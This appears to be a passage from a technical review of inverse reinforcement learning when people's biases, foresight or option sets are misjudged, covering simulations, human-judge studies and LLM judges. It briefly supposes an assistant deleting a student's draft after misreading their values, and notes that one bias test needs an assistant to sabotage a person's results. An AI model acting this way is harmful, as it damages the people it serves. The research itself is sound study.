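Better statistics can't correct a wrong model of how a person chooses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes statistical misspecification, in which the observer's formulas can't represent the quantities they should estimate, from behavioural misspecification, in which the person doesn't choose in the assumed way. Under behavioural misspecification, the method still returns a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the person's.

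According to Skalse and Abate, even an observer with the right planner can't guarantee that optimizing the inferred reward function will produce the best policies once the consequences of actions change. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by letting the observer choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. The observer first tries each available environment, then picks the ones that will reveal most about the parts of the reward function still uncertain. The value lost by using the inferred reward function in any of these environments falls roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

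The guarantee assumes that the expert is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. To allow for error in the assumed amount of randomness, Villin and colleagues add a term proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually as the expert's choices get worse, and gives little protection when the mistakes are large.

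### Choosers who are still learning

Two other papers from 2026 replace the assumption that people choose near-optimally. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) is about people who choose badly at first because they don't yet know what they like, such as someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they prefer thrillers. The observer sees only which films this person picks, not how much they enjoy them.

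One version assumes that the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that the average value they lose per choice (their regret) shrinks towards zero. An assistant can then simply assume that the person's most recent choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person loses a total of 10 over their first 100 films, an assistant using this rule loses at most 11.

But the observer can't learn how much the person likes anything else. Someone who watches only thrillers may dislike all other films or enjoy every kind equally, and has no regret in either case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can recover the full reward function of every no-regret learner. An assistant would know to recommend thrillers to this person, but wouldn't know what to recommend once they had seen them all.

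The other version assumes that the person follows the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of their own rewards that become accurate with experience. This person sometimes picks the second-best and third-best options, and how often they do so shows how much they like them. The observer counts how often the person has chosen each option and applies the formula in reverse:

estimated reward of option a = ln( share of choices that went to a ) / β + a constant

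If the person's total error in judging their own rewards grows as the square root of the number of choices, the observer's total error grows at almost the same rate, so the average error per choice shrinks towards zero. The guarantee requires the observer to know β, and it weakens if the person rarely picks some of the options.

Both versions assume that experience removes the person's mistakes. This is plausible for films, which people can judge soon after choosing them, but less so for a patient who has one treatment and never finds out whether they were ill. The assumption also excludes the person who takes the doughnut every day while valuing the salad more, because their average loss never shrinks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their Boltzmann learner doesn't reflect the limits of human reasoning, and leave more realistic learners for future work.

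### Reward sets without an optimal chooser

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, don't assume any particular planner. Their observer watches several people who share the same reward function and is given a limit, ε, on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best. The observer keeps every reward function under which all of these people stay within their limits. This produces a set of reward functions, called the feasible set, instead of a single estimate.

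If the limits are correct, the true reward function is always in the feasible set, and adding people can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that, under either of two conditions, the best behaviour under the remaining reward functions is also at least approximately the best under the true one. The first condition is that some mixture of the observed behaviours is close to the best and the limits are small. The second is that, for every seriously wrong reward function, at least one person's behaviour would break their limit if that reward function were true. This second condition can hold even if nobody's behaviour is close to the best.

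In one example of this, a 20 by 20 grid had 20 hidden short cuts, and each simulated person knew about only one, so nobody performed well overall. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred reward function. The shortfall was 0.389 with one person and 0.043 with 20. With a maximum entropy method given the same data, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. That method gives high rewards to whatever people do often, and most people missed most of the short cuts.

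Kim and colleagues found a similar advantage when they trained a small language model on arithmetic tasks using five simulated demonstrators, each of which could use only one of five tools correctly. The model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one in 70% of comparisons on average, compared with 32% for the maximum entropy method. In both experiments, the demonstrators made different mistakes, so one demonstrator's behaviour could correct a wrong inference drawn from another's, which would not be possible if they all shared the same bias.

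The feasible set can also contain useless reward functions, such as one that gives the same reward to everything. Kim and colleagues pick the reward function in the set under which the observed behaviour most outperforms a policy known to be much worse. This is another assumption about values, since someone has to know that the comparison policy is worse.

The limits are the main assumption. They rule out the anti-greedy explanation, in which people fail at everything they do, because it would make every choice as bad as possible. The greedy explanation, in which everything a person does is exactly what they want, can still fit a single person's behaviour. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking how well the results perform, but that check needs an independent measure of success.

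Suppose the salad is worth 0.65 more than the doughnut to two people. The first always takes the doughnut, and the second always takes the salad. If the observer knows that the first person loses at most 0.7 per lunch and the second at most 0.1, the salad must be worth between 0.1 less and 0.7 more than the doughnut, a range that includes the true value. If the observer sets the first person's limit at 0.3 instead, the range excludes the true value, and observing more lunches won't correct the error. To set the limit at 0.7, someone must already have a good idea of how much better the salad is.

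## Simulated choosers whose values are known

Researchers can't directly measure how much a real person prefers salad to doughnuts, so they can't score an observer's estimate of that preference. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, consider an experiment that collects people's reward functions along with their behaviour and tests whether an observer can infer the reward functions from the behaviour. The experimenters would first have to infer those reward functions themselves, from people's behaviour or statements. If they misjudged the biases in that evidence, an observer could match the experimenters' estimates perfectly and still be wrong about what people want.

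Researchers often simulate the chooser. They pick a reward function, give it to a program whose planner has a particular bias, and let the program produce choices. A second program, the observer, receives only the choices and infers a reward function, which the researchers compare with the one they picked. They can also give a simulated chooser exactly one bias, whereas real people have several at once.

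### Biases as changes to one equation

Many of these simulations start from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state to a chooser who plans perfectly:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × ( r(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′) )

Here s is the current state, a is an action, and s′ is a state that may follow. P is the probability that s′ follows, r is the reward for reaching it, and γ is the discount factor. The value of a state is what the chooser can expect from the best available action, counting the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. V appears on both sides, so a program computes it by value iteration, which sets every value to zero and then applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing. After h rounds, the values include rewards up to h steps away.

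Chan and colleagues create biased choosers by changing one part of the equation at a time. Suppose a walker can either cross a frozen pond or take a path around it to a certain reward smaller than 4. Crossing has an 80% chance of gaining 4 and a 20% chance of falling in and losing 10. (These numbers are invented.) Crossing has an expected value of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so a rational walker crosses if the certain reward is below 1.2.

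A myopic walker plans with only h rounds of value iteration. If h is 2 and the reward of 4 lies three steps beyond the ice, the walker accounts for the danger but not the reward, so it never crosses.

An optimistic walker multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × (r + γV)), then rescales the results to sum to 1. With ω = 0.1, the walker puts the chance of a safe crossing at 94% instead of 80%, so crossing seems worth 3.2. A negative ω makes the walker pessimistic.

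A loss-averse walker replaces each gain r with ln(1 + r) and each loss r with −c × ln(1 + |r|). With c = 2, this walker crosses only if the certain reward is below about 0.4. Chan and colleagues call this change to the rewards the prospect bias, although it does not include the distorted probabilities of prospect theory.

They also simulate hyperbolic discounting, a discount factor that is too low, a mistaken sense of control over random events, and a tendency to care only about the best moment of an experience. Including Boltzmann noise, they simulate eight departures from rational planning in total.

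### The cost of treating bias as noise

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random decision problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to either of two states. Three states gave a reward when the chooser left them, and each reward had four possible values, giving 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. The observer saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and applied Bayes' rule exactly, so any errors came from the choices or the assumed planner rather than from approximation.

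The observer's score is its log loss, −ln of the credence it ends up giving to the true reward function. An observer certain of the true function scores 0, and one that ignores the choices and gives each of the 64 candidates equal credence scores ln 64, or about 4.16.

When the observer assumed that every chooser followed the Boltzmann formula with β = 10, its estimates of biased choosers' values were often very poor. In some cases the loss exceeded 4.16, which means that the observer gave the true values less credence after watching the chooser than before, and would have done better to make no inference. This mistaken assumption also raised the loss by much more than the loss varied between biases when the observer had the right planner for each.

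A second set of simulations shows how this happens. A chooser moves around a slippery grid of 25 squares, which has a hole with a penalty of 10 and two squares with rewards between 0 and 4. A myopic chooser who looks at most four steps ahead walks to the nearby reward at the bottom, because the one at the top is too far away for it to consider. The Boltzmann observer assumes that the chooser compared the two and concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. An assistant with a longer planning horizon could reach the top easily, but this estimate would give it little reason to go there.

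### When a bias reveals more

Chan and colleagues then gave the observer the exact planner behind each set of choices. Seven of the eight departures from rationality, all except the prospect bias, revealed more about the chooser's values than rational choice did for at least one setting of their strength. The researchers had expected the values of rational choosers to be the easiest to infer. With 30 steps of behaviour, strong optimism (ω = 3.16) gave the best result, followed by a chooser who treated the possible outcomes of an action as almost equally likely, and then by Boltzmann noise with β = 10.

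This comparison uses the most informative strength of each bias. Many other strengths, especially the extreme ones, made inference harder, so the result doesn't imply that a typical biased person's values are easier to infer than a rational person's.

Rational behaviour can hide information because the same plan is often best under many reward functions. Suppose one option is worth θ, a positive whole number, and the other is worth nothing. A rational chooser always takes the first option, whether θ is 1 or 100. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if θ is 2 and 95% if θ is 3, so an observer who knows β and sees enough choices can work out θ. Chan and colleagues measure the difference by mutual information:

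I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ | π)

H(θ) is the observer's initial uncertainty about the reward function, and H(θ | π) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the whole policy π. In this example, the rational policy removes none of the uncertainty and the Boltzmann policy removes all of it.

Systematic bias can also make a chooser's values easier to infer. In one simulation, a driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, between or around two slower cars, while staying close to a target speed. Four candidate reward functions differ only in how heavily they penalise departures from that speed. The driver plans a few steps ahead, takes the first step and plans again. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars under all four reward functions. Drivers who plan three or five steps ahead also merge when the penalty is small, but when it is large enough they leave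 the road to overtake the car in front. They drive worse, but their choices reveal more about how much they care about speed.

| Measure | Driver plans 3 steps ahead | Driver plans 5 steps ahead | Driver plans 7 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.690 | 0.824 | 1.383 |
| Information gained | 0.696 | 0.562 | 0.004 |
| Similarity of estimated and true rewards | 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.350 |
| Return from using the estimate | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.856 |

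With four equally likely candidates, an observer that makes no inference has a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. The driver who plans seven steps ahead therefore reveals almost nothing. The most short-sighted driver gives a loss of 0.690, which is close to the ln 2, or 0.693, of an observer who has narrowed the four candidates down to two.

The last two rows come from a different method, which returns a single estimate. A similarity of 1 means the estimated weights are in exactly the right proportions, and a return of 1 matches the best possible driving. The most accurate estimate of the rewards came from the three-step driver, but it did not lead to the best driving. Chan and colleagues started this method's search at the true reward function, to keep it from settling on a poor answer nearby. The search therefore reached 0.999 by staying near the truth, which is easier than finding it from elsewhere.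 The observer knew each driver's planning horizon throughout.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. This would help only if the demonstrators kept to the planning horizon the robot assumed, and the researchers say studies with real people are needed.

### Knowing only the type of bias

Nobody has an exact model of how a real person plans, so Chan and colleagues also tested an observer that was given the type of bias but not its strength. In many cases it still inferred values better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. An observer also did better than under the Boltzmann assumption when it had the form of the bias slightly wrong, assuming a low discount factor when the chooser ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, or the other way round.

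The doughnut by the till shows why a rough correction can be enough. Its position adds 1.5 to its pull, and the salad is really worth 0.65 more. An observer who puts the extra pull at 1.0 infers that the salad is worth 0.15 more, which understates the difference but still leads the observer to rank the two foods correctly. An observer who puts it at 0.5 would wrongly rank the doughnut higher.

In these tests the researchers told the observer what type of bias to look for. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that someone's actions don't always reveal whether they are biased at all. Their chooser repeatedly picks among options that either succeed or fail, and learns from the results it perceives. Suppose one option succeeds 60% of the time but the chooser overlooks a third of all successes. The chooser perceives a 40% success rate and treats the option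 exactly as an unbiased chooser would if it really succeeded 40% of the time. An observer who sees only the actions and doesn't know the true success rates has to guess which of the two choosers it is watching.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, is easier to expose. If the observer can make a trusted option fail many times in a row, an unbiased chooser will abandon it, while a chooser with a strong enough confirmation bias will keep taking it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a limited number of forced failures is enough to tell the two apart, provided the chooser is confident in the option at the start. The test doesn't work on the chooser who overlooks successes, because a run of forced failures looks the same to that chooser as to an unbiased one. The test also requires an assistant to spoil a person's results on purpose.

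### Learning the planner from data

Another approach is to have a program learn the bias instead of specifying it in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys late nights of writing. An assistant might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

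Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone can't separate a planner from a reward function, so Shah and colleagues needed further assumptions. They assumed throughout that a chooser plans in the same way on similar tasks. In one version they also assumed that the observer knows the true rewards for some of the tasks, and in another that the chooser is close to optimal.

The learned planner is a neural network whose structure imitates value iteration. It takes in a map and a set of rewards and returns a policy. When some rewards are known, the procedure has two steps:

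1. Train the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, until it reproduces the chooser's policies, including the mistakes.
2. Freeze the network. For each of 1,000 other tasks, adjust the rewards until the network's policy matches the observed one.

When no rewards are known, the network first learns to imitate simulated optimal choosers. The program uses this network to estimate the rewards, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 observed policies. Because the network starts out near-optimal, it is unlikely to turn into a planner that minimizes reward, paired with reversed rewards.

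Each task was a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Shah and colleagues simulated an optimal chooser, two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, and myopic, overconfident and underconfident choosers, plus a noisy version of each, for 12 in total. They scored each method by planning optimally with the rewards it inferred, then measuring the true reward this plan earned as a percentage of the maximum possible.

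Averaged over all the choosers, a network trained to expect optimal behaviour earned 67.0%, and one trained to expect Boltzmann noise earned 79.7%. The learned planner earned 86.4% when it started near-optimal and 89.5% when it had some known rewards. Without either assumption it earned 2.6%, about the same as a randomly chosen reward function.

Learning the bias therefore helped, but using a neural network as the planner reduced performance. When watching the optimal chooser, the observer earned 98.1% with an exact planner and about 87% with the learned planners. The exact planner also did better than the version with known rewards on all five noise-free biased choosers, even though it did not account for their biases. For the overconfident chooser, the figures were 97.5% and 82.1%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss of precision far outweighs the benefit of learning the bias, and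 expected the method to become practical only with better networks.

In their full results, however, the exact planner did very badly with several noisy choosers and averaged only 71.9% over all twelve. The loss therefore outweighs the benefit mainly for choosers whose errors are purely systematic.

The results are also a clear example of the problem that Steinhardt and Evans described, in which better predictions come with worse values. Shah and colleagues tested how well each version predicted the chooser's actions after they moved the walls of the grid. For the optimal chooser, the version without either assumption predicted best, getting 72.4% of actions right, but its inferred rewards earned 2.6%. The exact planner predicted 25.7% of the actions, and its inferred rewards earned 98.1%. Several actions are often equally good on these grids, which makes high accuracy difficult, but that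 doesn't explain the reversed order. A researcher who had only the choices, as with real people, and selected the version that best predicted them would have picked the one with the worst rewards.

In December 2020, Shah told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast about AI safety research, that he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. Shah also explained that the score depended mostly on finding the most rewarding square, so an observer could misjudge many of the other rewards and still score well.

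By then Shah no longer accepted his original reason for the work, that a superintelligent system would maximise some utility function and so needed the right one. He was not convinced that the paper would matter at all for aligning such systems, and said he would not bet on it. He was fairly confident that inferring a reward function from behaviour and then optimising it perfectly would not work. He still wanted assistants to infer people's preferences, but mainly by asking questions, reading, and checking their plans with the people concerned. When Filan suggested that watching people might make up a fifth of this, Shah said he had imagined much less.

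*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids the earlier method's imprecise planner by training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples in which both are known. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it came close to the maximum score for all 12 choosers. This suggests that the earlier method was limited by its approximate planner, not by a lack of information in the behaviour. But the new method needs a large set of true rewards for training, which researchers have in simulation because they wrote them. It also works only if the people it later observes make the same kinds of mistakes as the choosers in its training examples.

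### Mistakes about the available options

An observer with a good model of how someone chooses can still be wrong about which options they were choosing from. The Boltzmann formula divides by a sum over all the options on offer, so the observer has to decide which options to include. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. But the shopper noticed only one bag, so their choice isn't evidence of which they would prefer.

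The inference can also move towards the reverse of the true values. Suppose someone values salad at 3, soup at 2, a doughnut at 1 and crisps at 0. They arrive late, when only doughnuts and crisps are left, and take a doughnut. An observer thinks they chose from salad, soup and doughnuts. With β = 1, the true values give a 9% chance of picking the doughnut from that menu, while the reversed values (0, 1, 2 and 3) give a 67% chance. This choice shifts the observer's odds by about 7.4 to 1 in favour of the reversed values. An observer who knew that the real choice was between doughnuts and crisps would shift the odds by 2.7 to 1 in favour of the true values.

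Freedman and colleagues tested such errors on four grids containing lava. The observer knew the value of reaching the goal but had to infer how much the chooser disliked lava and each extra step. The simulated chooser took the best route on their own list, and the observer interpreted that choice using a different list. Regret was the true reward lost by acting on this inference instead of the one from the correct list.

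In the worst case, the person could choose only between two poor routes and took the one with slightly less lava. On the observer's list, this was the longest route and the one with the most lava, so the observer concluded that the person wanted a long walk through lava. This reversal can occur only if the observer's list includes better routes that the person didn't have and omits all the worse ones they rejected. The mean regret for this class of error was 2.06, and the largest was 24.7. When the observer's list contained all the person's routes plus a better one that was unavailable to them, the mean regret was 0.23. The median regret was zero for every class of error, so most of the mistaken lists did no harm.

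A plausible misunderstanding can also distort the estimate of a person's values. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because in ordinary language a goal is where one stops. The observer treated the goal as one of several sources of reward, so it counted a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal as one the person had rejected. This one extra route made the estimate very inaccurate, with a regret of 0.67.

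Freedman and colleagues suggest that observers should assume too many options rather than too few, because a longer list is more likely to include the worse options that a person turned down. When the best route was on both lists, having a longer list than the person's helped the observer very slightly on average. But the robot in the peanut example goes wrong by assuming too many options, so the advice makes a complete reversal less likely and errors like the robot's more likely. Freedman and colleagues also drew the lists mostly at random, whereas packaging designers influence what shoppers notice on purpose. An observer could instead estimate what a person tends to overlook, as Banerjee and colleagues do for simulated drivers.

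### Several biases at once

In most of these simulations, the chooser has one systematic bias, whose form the researchers specified. When Chan and colleagues' observer has the correct model of how the chooser plans, it has the same equation that generated the choices. Its scores are therefore an upper limit on what an observer could learn from someone with that bias, not an estimate of how well inference would work on people.

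Combined biases can also change which planner is best. Suppose the walker at the pond is both optimistic (ω = 0.1), which makes crossing more attractive, and loss-averse (c = 2), which makes it less so. The walker now crosses if the certain reward is below 1.37, close to the rational walker's 1.2. An observer sees where the walker switches and knows everything except the size of the reward across the ice, which is really 4. An observer who assumes rational choice infers 4.2, one who corrects only for optimism infers 2.2, and one who corrects only for loss aversion infers 8.8. Assuming rational choice gives the closest estimate because the two biases' effects nearly cancel.

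Chan and colleagues' warning about the Boltzmann assumption may therefore overstate the problem for people whose biases offset one another and understate it for people whose biases all act in the same direction. Their encouraging result about knowing only the type of bias is also less secure, because an observer who correctly identifies one of two biases can infer values less accurately than one who ignores both.

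Few simulations address this directly. Shah and colleagues' noisy choosers combine one systematic bias with random error. Schwarzer and colleagues go somewhat further. Their simulated robot arm should show where a goal is, but it circles a point some distance away. Their method inferred rewards from this behaviour, and a second program trained on those rewards covered 93% of the distance to the true goal, compared with 96% for a program trained on the true rewards. Programs trained with ordinary imitation methods ended up no closer to the goal than they started.

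The method did particularly well with consistent errors, even large ones, because each goal still produced distinct behaviour. A network can learn to correct a fixed offset, but it can't recover information lost to random movement. Reaching 93% required 1,280 training tasks, each with 10,000 situations labelled with their true reward. With 80 tasks and 100 labels each, the figure fell to 50%. An arm that circles the wrong point is also very different from a person whose optimism, loss aversion and short-sightedness vary with the situation.

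Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let how far ahead a person plans vary with the situation. Their model combines planners that look different distances ahead and weights each one according to the situation. They fitted it to 52 people crossing a road in a computer game and 47 people driving in another. On new episodes, it predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers', compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight.

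Because these were real people, the researchers had no true reward function to compare with the inferred one. They instead compared it with the rewards from the standard method and found average correlations of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. This agreement doesn't show that either method is right, since both could make the same mistake. Better prediction doesn't show that the inferred rewards are right either, because a program that copied people's actions without inferring any rewards predicted both groups even better, at 68.9% and 79.4%.

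To check the planner, Kim, Jeong and colleagues simulated behaviour from the fitted pedestrian model and tested whether their method could recover how much each person's foresight changed near a vehicle. The recovered ranking of people had a correlation of 0.90 with the true one. But they kept the policy for each planning distance fixed and estimated only how the model mixed these policies, so they didn't test whether the method could recover a reward function they had chosen.

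## Experiments in which people judge what someone else wants

Researchers who simulate a chooser can check an inferred reward function against the one they wrote. They have no such function for real people, so some compare the algorithm's inferences with those of human judges. They show the judges the behaviour that the algorithm was given, ask what the person wants, and treat agreement as evidence for the algorithm. Evans and colleagues tested their model of biased choice this way, assuming that people are experts at working out each other's preferences in simple, familiar settings.

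### Two ways to deal with a doughnut shop

A map shows a few streets with four places to eat: a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to the starting point, while D2 is next to the shortest route to the cafe. Alice sets off along that route and ends up eating at D2. This is a poor route whichever food she prefers, because D1 is closer if she wants a doughnut, and she should keep walking if she wants to eat at the cafe. Beth takes a longer route that avoids D2 and eats at the cafe.

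Both discount later rewards hyperbolically, so either of them can change her mind as a reward gets close. Alice is a naive planner, who assumes that her later self will weigh the options as she weighs them now. Beth is a sophisticated planner, who predicts her later choices correctly. Evans and colleagues describe both with two formulas that refer to each other:

P(a; s, d) ∝ exp( β · EU(a; s, d) )

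EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + k·d) + E[ EU(a′; s′, d + 1) ]

Here s is the person's position, a is a move, U is the utility the move brings at once, and d is how many steps ahead the person is imagining. The first line is the Boltzmann formula. The second adds the discounted utility of the move to the expected utility of everything that follows, which depends on the next move, a′. The two planners predict that move differently:

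- The naive planner uses P(a′; s′, d + 1). When she imagines standing outside D2, she still values the doughnut as something many steps away.
- The sophisticated planner uses P(a′; s′, 0), which is the rule she will follow when she gets there.

When either of them actually moves, d is 0.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose k = 1, the cafe is worth 10 and a doughnut is worth 6. D1 is 8 steps from the start and D2 is 9. The cafe is 11 steps away by the short route and 13 by the long one. At the start, the cafe's discounted value is 10/12 = 0.83 by the short route and 10/14 = 0.71 by the long one, compared with 0.67 for D1 and 0.60 for D2. Alice therefore takes the short route towards the cafe. One step from D2, the doughnut's discounted value is 6/2 = 3, while that of the cafe, three steps away, is 10/4 = 2.5, so she goes into D2 for a doughnut.

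Beth knows that the short route would end at D2, so she values that route at only 0.60 and takes the long one. If the long route were closed, she would settle for D1. If the cafe were worth more than 12, she would correctly expect to resist D2 and would take the short route.

### What the routes reveal

The model infers five things about the walker from the route: the utility of each restaurant, their beliefs about which restaurants are open, how steeply they discount, how noisy their choices are, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or non-discounting. It calculates how probable the route is under each combination and updates with Bayes' rule.

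In the invented example, if Alice is naive and makes no random errors, the cafe must be worth between 8 and 12. If it were worth less than 8, she would have gone to D1, and if it were worth more than 12, she would have walked past D2. So although she ate a doughnut, her route is evidence that she values the cafe more. Under the model, the other explanation for her route is that her choices are very noisy.

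If the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not have known, she could also have been on her way there and gone to the cafe only when she found it shut. Her route suggests that she likes noodles if the model assumes she strongly believed the shop was open, but it gives no evidence either way if the model assumes she didn't believe this.

In the most striking case, the walker eats at the doughnut chain in two of three episodes and at the cafe in the other, reaching it by Beth's detour. The model assigns a probability of 0.59 ± 0.05 to the walker preferring the cafe. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the detour as noise, which makes its predictions of what the walker will do next uncertain.

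A probability of 0.59 is odds of only about 1.4 to 1, which is far from certainty. The probability also depends on the model's prior, and would be higher if the prior gave less weight to very noisy choice.

### The judges' answers

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's route or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and had already seen two episodes that suggested a preference for the cafe. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above explanations such as wanting variety or liking a long walk. This shows that people find temptation a plausible explanation when someone suggests it. The experiment doesn't test whether people can infer the preference, because the earlier episodes had already suggested it.

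The second experiment removed those hints. The judges, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's, wrote their own explanations, which the researchers sorted into categories. The model's three leading explanations for each route matched the judges'. Judges did cite temptation, but less often than false beliefs (Alice didn't know D1 was open, or Beth thought the noodle shop was) and simple preferences (Alice liked D2's doughnuts better). Those two more popular explanations both describe a walker who chooses sensibly given what they believe and like.

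In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes and judged whether the walker preferred the cafe or the doughnut shop. Evans and colleagues report that 54% said the cafe, with a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, and describe this as a majority that agreed with the model. The resulting range, 47% to 61%, includes an even split.

The margin also looks too small. For 50 yes-or-no answers it should be

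1.96 × √( 0.54 × 0.46 / 50 ) ≈ 0.14

or 14 points, which gives a range from 40% to 68%. Seven points is the size of one standard error, so the researchers may have reported that instead. Another possibility is that the judges gave graded answers, which could vary less. If the answers were yes or no, 27 people chose the cafe and 23 the doughnut shop. Fifty people tossing coins would produce at least 27 votes for the cafe about a third of the time.

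The result counts against the idea that everyone takes the most frequent choice to be the preferred one, because then almost nobody would have said the cafe. But it doesn't show how many judges reasoned about temptation and how many guessed. The 54% is close to the model's 0.59, but that isn't evidence of a match, because the model's figure is one observer's degree of confidence. If all fifty judges had shared that confidence and named the more likely preference, all fifty would have said the cafe.

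### Sweets and electric shocks

*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) tested judges on many more choices. In the study, 85 students ranked 47 cards, each showing a person's choice from up to five bags of sweets. The chosen bag always contained a sweet called X, and the students ranked the cards by how strongly each suggested that the person liked X. Choosing a bag with only X over a bag with four other sweets is strong evidence of liking X, while choosing X and three other sweets over a single sweet is weak evidence, since almost anyone would do that.

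The researchers compared these rankings with a model that adds up the values of the sweets in each bag, assumes Boltzmann choice and applies Bayes' rule. In their worked example, every sweet is worth either 1 or 2, and the expected value of X is 1.40 before anyone chooses. It rises to 1.51 if someone takes X over one other sweet, and to 1.56 if they take X when two other sweets are offered separately.

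The model's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking, where 1 means the same order. For about half the students, the bags contained electric shocks instead of sweets, and the cards showed how well someone tolerated shock X. The correlation for this group was 0.90. These students also agreed less with one another, and a rule based on a single feature of the choice, such as the number of shocks in the chosen bag, fitted 21 of the 39 better than the full model did. Students therefore reasoned in different ways, despite the high correlation with their average ranking.

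Even the 0.98 is weak evidence about which planner the students had in mind. Two other formulas for noisy choice gave 0.97 and 0.96 for sweets, and a model of a chooser who never makes errors ranked the choices in nearly the same order. Jern and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which the error-free model made a different prediction. If someone always picks the best option, seeing them repeat a choice adds no information. But the 30 participants treated repeated choices as stronger evidence of a preference, so they expected something closer to Boltzmann rationality than to perfect choice.

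These results are compatible with the judges' willingness to explain Alice's route by temptation. A choice between visible bags of sweets involves no delay, no probabilities to misjudge and no overlooked option, so the students had little reason to suspect a systematic mistake. The experiments show that people reason much like an IRL observer with a Boltzmann planner in a setting where that planner is reasonable, but they don't show what people do when the planner is wrong.

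### Language models as judges

Language models can also predict what people will choose and infer what they like. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues tested both abilities in GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3.

For prediction, they used 9,831 pairs of gambles from Peterson and colleagues' data set. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value. People's actual choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.61, and the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, reached 0.64. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions correlated less with both the rule (0.28) and people's choices (0.48). In a smaller test, its predictions for a monkey matched human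 choices better than its predictions for men and women of various ages.

Two features of the test probably exaggerate the gap. First, the person in the prompt was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which encourages an expected value calculation. Second, the rule predicts that each gamble is either always or never chosen, as did the models when they reasoned step by step, while the human data are percentages. A group that slightly favored the better gamble every time would still have a correlation below 1 with the rule.

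In April and May 2024, the researchers tested inference by having the models compare the 47 choices from Jern and colleagues two at a time, then turned the results into rankings. The table shows rank correlations for models that reasoned step by step. The "rational model" is Bayesian inference with a Boltzmann planner, and it orders the choices by the estimated value of X.

| Comparison | Sweets | Shocks |
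|---|---|---|
| People and the rational model | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o and the rational model | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o and people | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B and people | 0.66 | 0.53 |

GPT-4o drew nearly the same conclusions as people about sweets. People's conclusions about shocks departed further from the rational model, and GPT-4o's were closer to people's than to the model's.

Liu and colleagues conclude that language models share the human habit of expecting others to be rational. They overstate the sweets experiment when they cite it as showing that people attribute almost perfectly rational choice to others, since the participants who saw repeated choices expected errors. A 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, which they also cite, is better evidence of the habit. People in that study expected others' choices between risky options to depart from expected value in the same ways as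 their own, but less strongly. Liu and colleagues didn't collect human predictions for their own gambles, so they couldn't compare how much people and language models overestimate rationality.

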